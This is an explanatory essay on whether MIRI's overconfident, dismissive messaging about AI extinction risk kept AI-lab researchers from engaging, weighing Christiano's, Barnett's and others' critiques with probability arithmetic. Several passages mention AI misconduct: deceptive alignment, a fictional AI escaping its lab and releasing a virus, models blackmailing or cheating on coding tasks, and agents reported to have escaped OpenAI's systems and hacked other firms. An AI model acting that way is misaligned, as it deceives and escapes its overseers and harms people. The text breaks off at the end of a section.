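# MIRI's Blunt Style and Near-Certainty of Doom, and Whether They Kept AI Lab Researchers from Engaging

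## What is MIRI, and what is its way of speaking accused of?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns against building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at essentially every mental task. Its leaders think that if anyone builds such an AI with present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone on Earth, and they say so bluntly. Many of the people who object to this style do technical safety work at AI companies and share part of the worry. They complain that MIRI sounds more certain than anyone could be, treats other people's efforts with contempt, and gives willing researchers nothing to do. As a result, they say, the people best placed to act on the warning found it easy to ignore. MIRI answers that anyone who holds such a belief must state it plainly, and that softer warnings have failed.

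### The institute and its readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, the goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, which is nearly the opposite of the view he now holds with certainty. After looking into it, he decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

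Between 2006 and 2012 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the community blog LessWrong grew out of them. The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent the next several years on the mathematical foundations of alignment. Nate Soares left a job as a Google engineer to join in 2014 and is now MIRI's president. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares told a podcast in 2026 he had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. The pessimism extends to MIRI's own work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push the institute had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

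The other side of the dispute consists of researchers at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of those who work on safety there read Yudkowsky or LessWrong before they joined the field, and Yudkowsky also influenced or helped founders of the labs. Transformer's *Book Review* describes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as an early acolyte of the movement Yudkowsky helped start, and says that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to their first major backer, Peter Thiel. Sam Altman of OpenAI once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", AGI being artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. Even open opponents such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who write that their critics accuse them of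 work that will destroy the world, call Yudkowsky the safety community's "central figure".

So the charge that MIRI's style drove lab researchers away is mostly about people who already knew the arguments, often in detail. From outside, it can be hard to tell someone who read the case closely years ago and came to disagree from someone who gave up at the first insult.

### The central claim, and the number attached to it

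MIRI believes that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers want it to have. It expects that a superintelligence built with today's methods would end up with other goals and pursue them with abilities far beyond ours, and that everyone would die. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction for newcomers, states that "the expected outcome is human extinction" (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

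People in the field often summarize their view as a number called p(doom), the probability they assign to AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalled that Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a 2023 Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom).

The figures that MIRI's leaders give are high, but they measure different things. A reporter for The New York Times, in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), wrote that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5 percent. Soares said in October 2026 that he thought it more than 50 percent likely that humanity did not have another decade. Soares's lower number may not reflect a milder view, because it has a deadline and allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by then. As a made-up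 example, suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to superintelligence arriving within ten years and a 95 percent chance to everyone dying if it does. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, that person's p(doom) for the decade is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 percent. A speaker can therefore be nearly sure of the conditional claim (if anyone builds it, everyone dies) and much less sure of what will happen.

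Soares compares his confidence about an AI catastrophe to that of someone watching an opponent sit down against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The spectator is sure Carlsen will win but doesn't know which piece will deliver mate. Soares also says of the catastrophe, "I don't think it's inevitable", because governments could still stop the AI from being built. Yudkowsky has been gloomier, and has written that he does not expect them to.

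People outside MIRI also give high numbers. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying that 10 percent within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and then, in April 2024, that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent.

### From the 2021 conversations to the 2026 anniversary

The statements that critics have in mind begin in late 2021, when MIRI published a series of long written discussions between its staff and other safety researchers about how hard alignment is and how fast AI would improve. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the collected series, lists among the participants Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo, by then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) called the logs "relatively raw and unedited", so readers saw Yudkowsky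 losing patience or conceding a point more or less as it happened. During this period he wrote, "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim", and added that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes from its opening line: "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

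"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" followed in June 2022 and remains Yudkowsky's fullest statement of why he expected disaster. He introduced it as a badly organised set of rants, published because several attempts at a well-organised version had failed, and he told readers who did not already accept two of its premises to find another introduction. The tone makes it easy to miss a concession in the same preamble. He would accept a powerful AI that did one world-changing task with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, and did not demand proof of safety or a perfect match with human values. He also thought alignment was possible in principle and expected people to solve it if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he argued that the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

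Yudkowsky's article in TIME, published on 29 March 2023, took the message to a general audience. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He wrote that he respected the signatories but had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. If someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, he expected literally everyone to die, which he described not as a remote chance but as "the obvious thing that would happen". He wrote that making such a system safe could take thirty years or more, and that people would have to get it right on the first attempt.

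He then argued that survival required governments to impose an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for their own militaries. They would also have to shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every specialised chip sold. They should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside the agreement, and nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to enforce the ban. The article ends with variations on "Shut it all down."

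The airstrike sentence drew the most attention, and within two days Yudkowsky had added clarifications. He wrote that he meant the allies should destroy the data centre by conventional means, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that declined to sign. He said the allies should announce this policy well in advance, because unclear threats start wars. He cited Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but granted that an alliance striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. The clarifications are careful in substance but harsher in tone than the article, and they say that critics who had called the proposal violent "ought to be ashamed of themselves".

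MIRI says the article was TIME's most visited page for a week and that the calm reaction of non-specialists surprised the institute. That surprise helped change MIRI's priorities. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called "broad public communication and policy change" the new top priority. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hope that governments would agree to halt development, and the newsletter gave these as the reasons for the change. A separate communications strategy followed on 29 May 2024.

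The turn changed MIRI's intended audience. According to Bourgon, MIRI aimed its outreach at technical people who might do relevant research until 2023, and afterwards at policymakers and people who might influence them, including AI researchers and the general public. In a dissenting note in the January announcement, someone at MIRI objected to this emphasis. The dissenter expected more from persuading decision-makers at the labs and building agreement among researchers, preferably with empirical evidence, than from making philosophical arguments to the public.

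*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. Its central sentence, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, says that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods would give such an AI goals its makers never intended. They illustrate the danger with a fictional system that escapes its lab, runs copies of itself on unwatched machines and eventually releases a virus. They wrote the book for the public, and it reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Lab researchers had met most of it before. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, traces roughly the first two thirds to mailing lists, papers and blogs from 2005 to 2008.

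A year later, on 16 September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary in much the same voice MIRI had used five years earlier. It gave away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and reviewed the year's events, most importantly the AI agents that had broken out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies that summer. OpenAI, they wrote, had come "kinda-sorta clean about it" at the end of July.

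### Three charges, and three meanings of "engagement"

Critics usually make three complaints about this record together, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

**Too certain.** The standard here is calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Of the claims someone makes at 90 percent confidence, nine in ten should turn out true. For a well-calibrated speaker, going from 95 to 99.5 percent cuts the chance of being wrong tenfold, from one in twenty to one in two hundred, though the step sounds small in conversation. Nobody can keep such a tally for human extinction, which happens once or never, so a critic has to challenge the argument behind the number or the speaker's record on other forecasts. Wording also affects how sure someone sounds. "The obvious thing that would happen" conveys a confidence that a bare percentage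 does not, and a speaker may sound surer than they are.

One complaint is that MIRI's tone is **too dismissive**, meaning that it is contemptuous and impatient and habitually treats disputed claims as settled. The TIME article has examples, several of them aimed at the researchers' employers. Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI meant to have a future AI do its alignment homework, and that merely hearing this should make any sensible person panic. He also wrote that DeepMind "has no plan at all" and that anyone who talked of arms races was a fool. Whether DeepMind had a plan in March 2023 is a question of fact, and if it had none, any offense came from the fact itself, whereas calling people fools adds nothing that anyone could check.

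MIRI's January 2024 update says that the field has mostly worked on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties", or has assumed those difficulties away. A lab researcher who believes this will conclude that their current project is probably worthless. The complaint is that MIRI did not name a better project they could start right away. A more polite tone or a lower p(doom) would not address this complaint.

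Critics allege that MIRI's way of speaking reduced "engagement", a word they use for at least three things: reading an argument, answering it in public, and changing one's work because of it. Researchers often do one without the others. Two lab researchers, Shah and Ngo, answered Yudkowsky at great length in 2021, but their answers don't show whether anyone at DeepMind or OpenAI then did anything differently. A researcher can also read everything MIRI publishes and never write about it, or take up a problem that MIRI made famous without mentioning where it came from. The claim that the labs ignored MIRI might therefore be false if it means they didn't read its arguments, half true if it means they didn't answer them, and largely true if it means they didn't change their work.

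Each charge needs its own evidence because the faults are independent. If nine in ten patients with a disease die within the year, a doctor who says so curtly is rude but accurate, while a courteous colleague who says one in ten is badly wrong, though patients may well prefer the colleague. Similarly, evidence that Yudkowsky was insulting would not show that 99.5 percent is too high, and evidence that the number is too high would not show that it put anyone off. The claim about lost engagement is causal, so it needs evidence about what particular researchers read, wrote and worked on, and about what they would have done had the same argument been put more gently. Some of them may not have engaged simply because they thought MIRI was mistaken.

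## Is MIRI more certain than its arguments allow?

Nate Soares stated his confidence most plainly in July 2022, after several people took him to be arguing that an AI catastrophe was unlikely but so bad that it deserved attention anyway. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) corrected them and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. That figure covers only AI with the wrong goals, not people misusing an obedient AI, and it already allows for the chance that humanity somehow avoids the alignment problem.

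Yudkowsky is more reluctant to give numbers, though he once told a New York Times reporter 99.5 percent. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that people use p(doom) as a kind of astrological sign. He thinks a useful estimate would depend on what humanity does, and that two people with the same number may have very different pictures of the world. He also thinks that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully, and that forcing an intuition into one may distort it. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. When a reader suggested that "Death with Dignity" had started the trend of giving such numbers, Yudkowsky replied that the post was about changing the odds and had never tried to give an absolute figure.

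These are decent reasons not to compare numbers in casual conversation, but a sentence like "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" still conveys near-certainty without a number. Readers then have to guess the probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts Yudkowsky's at roughly 95 to 100 percent.

Max Harms, who researches alignment at MIRI, offers a different defence in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He says the 2025 book argues that everyone would die, which is a claim about AI, and not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes one short introductory book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. On his account, their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. This is a reasonable defence where general readers are concerned, though some critics wondered why the book would then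 have such a title. It doesn't help much with lab researchers, many of whom had read the longer arguments years before and still could not see what justified the last part of MIRI's confidence.

### Christiano's nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements

Paul Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, and he had argued with Yudkowsky for years. In June 2022 he answered Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* begins with nineteen agreements, in which Christiano conceded a great deal. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He did not expect a consensus about the danger until the danger was close, and he was not sure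 that a consensus would help. He also agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision.

In the first of his twenty-seven disagreements, Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone if they have failed. He rejects a stronger claim that he thinks Yudkowsky conflates with it, that nobody can learn much about alignment from experiments and failures before that point. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, and they can see how far they fall short in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. A company could still build a dangerous system without doing this work first. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem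 much harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about the order in which AI will gain abilities. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that hides its strength and then kills everyone with molecular machines. Christiano replies that companies train AI systems to do impressive things, so training will select against systems that hold back. He expects other AIs to have done slightly less impressive work, including work on alignment, before any AI can design such machines. He also thinks people could check much of that work, since in most fields verifying a solution is far easier than producing one.

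Christiano also objects to how Yudkowsky infers that alignment is very hard. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI or shut it down. Christiano considers this weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has put very little effort into the problem and MIRI could not have solved most of the problems that ordinary research fields routinely solve. Yudkowsky often shows that one version of a proposal would fail, but to show that a research direction is hopeless, he would have to rule out every version that future researchers might try. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky is far more open-minded about what future AIs might invent to cause trouble.

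Christiano calls Yudkowsky overconfident on five points, twice adding "wildly". He credits Yudkowsky with many good considerations and clear arguments, but finds his assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". On interpretability, he says he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made the same claims with moderate confidence. This is one of the few places where a critic says fairly directly that less confidence might have changed his reaction.

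He also thinks that people with Yudkowsky's views have not engaged very productively with those who disagree, and have often made such engagement hard. He doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which requires stating an opponent's view so well that others take you for a believer. In his opinion, someone who makes a very important contrarian claim based almost entirely on reasoning has a particular duty to write out that reasoning and answer legitimate objections.

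Christiano describes his own disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", so they are an expert's rival judgments. Someone who trusts neither man learns from them mainly that two people who know the subject well disagree widely. The complaint about missing arguments is stronger, because readers can check it against the text of the list.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made that complaint more precisely in a comment beneath Christiano's post. He argued that if Yudkowsky could justify his confidence, he would have much more to say about the details of his key ideas, such as human evolution and consequentialism (here, the tendency of a capable mind to choose actions for their results). In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that these ideas were hard to explain, which Ngo took as a sign that he didn't understand them well enough to be so sure. That inference seems a little hasty,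 since people can know things they explain badly, and Ngo himself granted that some of the people Yudkowsky had talked to were very bad at following him. But an outsider can't tell whether someone who explains an idea badly understands it or just has a strong hunch. Ngo still called the intuitions interesting and valuable, and asked people who shared them to work them out in detail, for instance with toy models.

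Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, thinks "overconfident" is the wrong criticism of Yudkowsky, because it suggests that he asked reasonable questions and gave answers that are too extreme. Turner thinks the questions themselves lack support. One of his examples is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. He considers the arguments for it flimsy. He thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning may well follow from its background assumptions, but that those assumptions don't hold for the AI that people actually build. Another reader added that Yudkowsky had probably fixed his assumptions before modern neural networks arrived. Someone replied that Yudkowsky's p(doom) was substantially lower then, so he must have changed his mind in response to evidence, though in the opposite direction from Turner.

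The difference between these critics matters for the question of style. If MIRI had put the chance of doom at 60 percent instead of 99, it would have answered much of Christiano's objection but almost none of Turner's.

### Can anything test the theory before the end?

Matthew Barnett has made a related charge, that MIRI's theory makes no predictions anyone can check in time. He raised it in 2024 in response to MIRI's communications strategy. He put the chance of extinction this century below 20 percent and took MIRI to put it above 80 percent unless governments imposed a pause. He argued that a model good enough to support such confidence should also yield novel predictions about the years before the disaster. He repeated the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They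 ask for a theory with evidence behind it, not for a look at an unfriendly superintelligence, and say that a theory of neural networks with no testable consequences for today's systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky had already answered this sort of charge in his March 2024 dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme points out that every past investor who withdrew money got 144 percent of it back after two years, and dismisses all doubts as theory. But an honest fund and a fraud would both pay their early investors, so investors can't tell from the payments which one this is. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. A system too weak to win a fight with humanity might behave well because it is friendly, because it has no coherent goals yet, or, at a later stage, because it knows what its makers want to see.

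Barnett and his co-founders complain that such reasoning would condemn anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone, and no sane person suspects poison. The fund and cookie analogies are both persuasive because we already know that honest funds rarely return a steady 20 percent a year and that colleagues are rarely poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligences, so we can't use either analogy to decide whether suspecting them is reasonable.

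The dialogue also discusses the word "unfalsifiable". If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss can refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to believe the second theory. Similarly, someone watching a man run blindly towards a cliff may not know whether he will be dead in five seconds, but that doesn't make it more scientific to predict that he will fly. The examples show that being easy to refute is different from being true. However, the coin example defends the person who says 50 percent. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that he can't know when the disaster will come, but gives much less support for near-certainty that it will.

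He relies for that on the claim that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them. This is sometimes clearly true. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Soares's comparison with a game against Magnus Carlsen relies on the same idea. Barnett called the claim a cop-out when applied to AI, and other critics observed that forecasts of the far future usually come with forecasts of the nearer future. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky next month.

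When the endpoint really is easier to predict, people have a well-tested theory of why things end up there, or a long record of games. Barnett asked what the equivalent is for AI. The chess comparison assumes a two-sided contest that the AI wants to win, and that everyone dies if it does. It therefore supports the claim that humanity would lose a war with a superintelligence, but leaves open whether there would be one. Kraus similarly separates two unsettled questions: whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and how hard it is to align an AI.

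Yudkowsky and Soares do point to some evidence from existing systems. The online supplement to their book lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including a model that blackmailed, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They say these look just like what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and distinctly human. Both camps read the same incidents as confirming their view, which suggests that neither had said beforehand what would count against it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Barnett and colleagues doubted that it mattered whether the behaviour was alien or human, since a selfish human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

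The reply also makes a more substantial point about MIRI's analogy with evolution. MIRI argues that evolution shaped humans to have children, yet humans came to like ice cream and use contraception. But evolution could work only on the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all of the numbers in the network that produce its behaviour. Barnett and his co-founders therefore expect training to shape the result much more closely, as when a child grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest and comes to condemn it too. Christiano had preferred a comparison with animal breeding. He guessed that humans bred carefully for friendliness would stay friendly well past today's range of ability, though perhaps not indefinitely. These arguments weaken the inference from evolution to near-certain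 failure, but they don't show that training will succeed.

Others have defended MIRI by noting that the charge of unfalsifiability also applies to the opposing view. Someone who expects powerful AI agents and no disaster makes, for now, the same predictions as someone who expects both, so nothing seen so far can show which of them is wrong. Another reader of the Mechanize essay argued that if a person can already think of a way to deceive a training process, that alone is reason to worry that a smarter AI will do it. Both points seem correct. They support worry, perhaps a great deal of it, but not near-certainty, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent is already worried.

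### Five steps or three routes

Much of the disagreement over the probability of doom comes from two ways of describing the same future. Critics list the things that must go wrong for everyone to die, while MIRI lists the things that must go right for anyone to live. If either list is long enough, it will make the outcome it describes look very unlikely.

In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of doom at 2.6 percent by multiplying his estimates for five steps, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly. He gave a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents at all, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that humanity doesn't shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80 percent that the AI is able to defeat us. He also observed that a pessimist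 who gives each of five steps a 90 percent chance ends up at 59 percent, and that at 80 percent a step the total is only 33 percent.

Harms calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, a name Yudkowsky coined about ten years earlier. People who multiply stages tend to pick cautious, middling probabilities, forget that disaster might happen in a way they haven't listed, and revise the later probabilities too little when they imagine the earlier stages going badly. Harms shows that multiplying stages can also make disaster look likely. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 gives humanity a modest-sounding 99 percent chance of surviving that year. Using the same number for every year puts the chance of disaster within the century at 63 percent.

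In parts of MIRI's case, any one of several routes would be enough to reach the conclusion. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims a "disjunctive character" for one such step, the claim that a machine able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans. Speed alone might be enough, or mathematical ability alone. When any one route is enough, moderate probabilities for each can produce a high overall probability. For example, if there are three independent ways to fail and each has a 50 percent chance, humanity avoids all three with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, and fails with probability 87.5 percent.

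That calculation depends mostly on the failures being independent, and the real dangers plainly share causes. Suppose, as an illustration, that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that each of the three failures has a 20 percent chance in a competent world and an 80 percent chance in an incompetent one. Each failure still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one drops from 87.5 to 74 percent. If the three always occurred together, it would be 50 percent.

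Soares anticipated this objection. He lists many things that must go right, such as the world having a workable way to use AI for good, researchers seeing every lethal problem in time, and the leading organisation telling real solutions from fake ones without leaking its technology. He grants that these are correlated, and that however many problems he adds, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. His confidence then rests mainly on his judgment of that competence. As evidence, he offers the American response to COVID-19 and the small share of AI research that he thinks even tries to address the lethal problems.

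Suppose someone agrees with the whole list but thinks humanity has a 30 percent chance of becoming much more competent about AI, and a 50 percent chance of surviving if it does. The chance of survival is then at least 15 percent, and the chance of ruin at most 85 percent. To keep his estimate of ruin above 90 percent, Soares must think at least one of the first two chances is lower, and alignment researchers have no special knowledge of either.

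A reader also pointed out that the list leaves out whether a rogue AI would actually beat humanity, a step that Soares seemed to treat as certain. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave reasons to think it would, including the game of Go, where a program that trained against itself for about 72 hours surpassed everything humans had learned in 2,500 years. These reasons support the missing step, but including it gives the argument one more step that has to hold. Christiano argues that there are also many ways for things to go well, since several quite different alignment methods might work and any one could be enough. The arithmetic can't decide between the two lists, because each rests on a prior assumption about whether disaster or survival needs the special explanation.

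### From 20 percent to 95

MIRI's defenders sometimes answer that 99 percent is not an extreme level of confidence. They are thinking in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. In base ten, the log-odds are 0 at 50 percent, about 1 at 90 percent, about 2 at 99 percent, and 6 at odds of a million to one. People hold many everyday beliefs at 3 or more. A contributor to the discussion of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* similarly says that well-calibrated people change their minds all the time about things they believe at 90 percent.

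The same scale also measures how strong the evidence must be to move a reader from 20 percent to 95 percent confidence in a claim. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, at 20 percent and 19 to 1 at 95 percent, so the likelihood ratio must be 19 ÷ 0.25, or 76.

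A single argument is rarely that strong. If each consideration is twice as likely to turn up in a doomed world as in a safe one, the reader needs more than six of them, and they have to be independent, so six versions of the analogy with evolution aren't enough. Starting from 20 percent, reaching 99 percent takes a ratio of 396, while reaching 50 percent takes only 4. A very good argument can therefore move a sceptical reader to even odds and still leave nearly all of MIRI's confidence unexplained.

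The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related limit. A coherent person should never think it more than 50 percent likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will rise tenfold. By the same rule, a lab researcher who puts the chance of doom at 20 percent should see at most a 21 percent chance (20 ÷ 95) of ever reaching MIRI's 95 percent. Someone at 95 percent should likewise see at most about a 6 percent chance of ever coming down to 20, so they are also claiming that they are very unlikely to learn anything in the coming years that would change their mind that much.

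A harder objection for the log-odds defence to answer is that well-informed people disagree. Most claims that a sensible person holds at 99 percent have no well-informed opponents. One critic asked how many beliefs anyone could name that are held at that level even though several people like Christiano think the opposite is more likely. Longterm Wiki gives Christiano's p(doom) as roughly 10 to 20 percent. If someone at 99 percent and someone at 15 percent regarded each other as equally reliable, averaging their probabilities would put both at 57 percent, and averaging their log-odds would put both at about 81 percent. Both methods are crude, but either would bring the more confident person well below 90 percent.

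MIRI does not consider its critics equally reliable, and holding a minority view isn't a mistake in itself. But someone who gives disagreement no weight at all needs a reason to think that the others are making an identifiable error. Christiano's demand for written-out arguments is therefore directly relevant to the probability MIRI assigns to doom. Pessimists also disagree about why they expect disaster. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned AI* doesn't count those differences as evidence of safety, but says that they make high probabilities harder to accept.

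Forecasters normally settle such doubts with a track record. Cosmos Institute gives the example of John Graunt, who in 1662 calculated from London's parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Human extinction is a single event, so it has no comparable record. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to check the forecast. If it is built and people survive, a forecaster who said 95 percent can truthfully reply that one in twenty such forecasts should fail. If governments ban it, the claim that building it would kill everyone is never tested.

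One outcome could still be strong evidence, even though it couldn't show whether anyone was well calibrated. Suppose one person thinks that building a superintelligence with present methods has a 95 percent chance of causing extinction, and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. If a company builds one that way and everyone lives, the outcome would count heavily against the first person's view, because the second had thought survival sixteen times more likely (80 ÷ 5).

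Critics also look at Yudkowsky's other forecasts. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, and concludes that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. Christiano mentions that Yudkowsky wrongly expected physicists to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, and wrongly thought that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. In Yudkowsky's favor, Longterm Wiki lists a 2021 bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. He gave it more than 16 percent, and it happened. This gives a forecaster at 16 percent a likelihood ratio of 2 over a rival at 8 percent, which is useful evidence but far less than 76. The bet was also about how fast AI would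 improve, and someone could be right about that but wrong about how hard AI is to align.

Together, the arguments seem to support a serious risk, perhaps higher than many lab researchers accept, but not near-certainty of doom. MIRI's years of failed attempts may give it private grounds for being nearly certain. But other people can't inspect those grounds, and Christiano has given a fair reason to think they are weaker than they seem to MIRI.

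### What the extra certainty changes at a lab

A safety researcher who accepts a risk of 10 to 20 percent doesn't need to share MIRI's near-certainty to be alarmed. Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk at 2.6 percent, calls even a risk that low insane, and urges his readers to look for jobs in alignment. Near-certainty does change what a person is willing to give up and which kinds of work look worthwhile.

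A high estimate of doom weakens the case for research less than one might expect. A project that halved the odds of disaster would lower a 15 percent risk to about 8 percent, a gain of 7 percentage points, and a 95 percent risk to about 90.5 percent, a gain of 4.5 points. People with either estimate should want the project done. The gain shrinks to almost nothing only near certainty, and at 99 percent it is about one point. A person who believes 99 percent will probably also doubt that any available project halves the odds, and that doubt makes lab work look futile more than the 99 percent estimate does. Harms protests that MIRI still values alignment research, which is his own job, and that Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt so that the research can catch up.

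The two positions lead to very different views of the halt itself. Suppose a worldwide ban removed the risk from AI entirely but brought a 10 percent chance of a comparable catastrophe, such as a nuclear war over its enforcement. Someone who puts the AI risk at 95 percent would see the ban as cutting the chance of catastrophe by 85 percentage points, and could accept almost any other harm in exchange. Someone at 15 percent would see a cut of only 5 points, and would have to weigh it against the medicines and other benefits that the ban delayed. Yudkowsky's willingness in TIME to accept some risk of nuclear exchange follows naturally from his estimate. To a researcher at 15 percent it could look reckless, even though both agree that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives.

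Excessive confidence in doom also leads people to neglect other risks, as *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* warns. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who finds MIRI's picture too binary, gives an example in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He notes that some dangers call for tighter control, such as restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties, while the danger that a few people seize power may call for spreading AI widely and making the labs more open. Someone who is almost sure that misaligned AI will kill everyone can choose control and accept the consequences, but a researcher who puts the chance at 15 percent has to keep weighing both dangers.

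Such a researcher might still favour a halt, since a 15 percent chance of killing everyone is far higher than any other industry would be allowed to impose. That would depend on how likely they think a ban is to hold, how long it would last and what its downsides would be. MIRI could debate these questions with them without first persuading them that the risk is 95 percent.

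## Did a dismissive tone stop researchers from answering?

That kind of debate needs people who will say publicly where they think MIRI is wrong. One reader commented under Christiano's reply to the List of Lethalities that he had also written a list of disagreements, which overlapped a good deal with Christiano's, but had kept it private.

Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He asked whether people had feared others' reactions to their disagreement until Christiano went first. He suspected that something similar had happened among pessimists, since the tone of discussion had changed quickly once he said outright that everybody was going to die. He wrote that anyone holding back objections needed to start talking, especially if they thought they had solutions.

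### Six reasons for keeping quiet

The reader, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment, took the question literally and ranked his true reasons by importance, including the unflattering ones.

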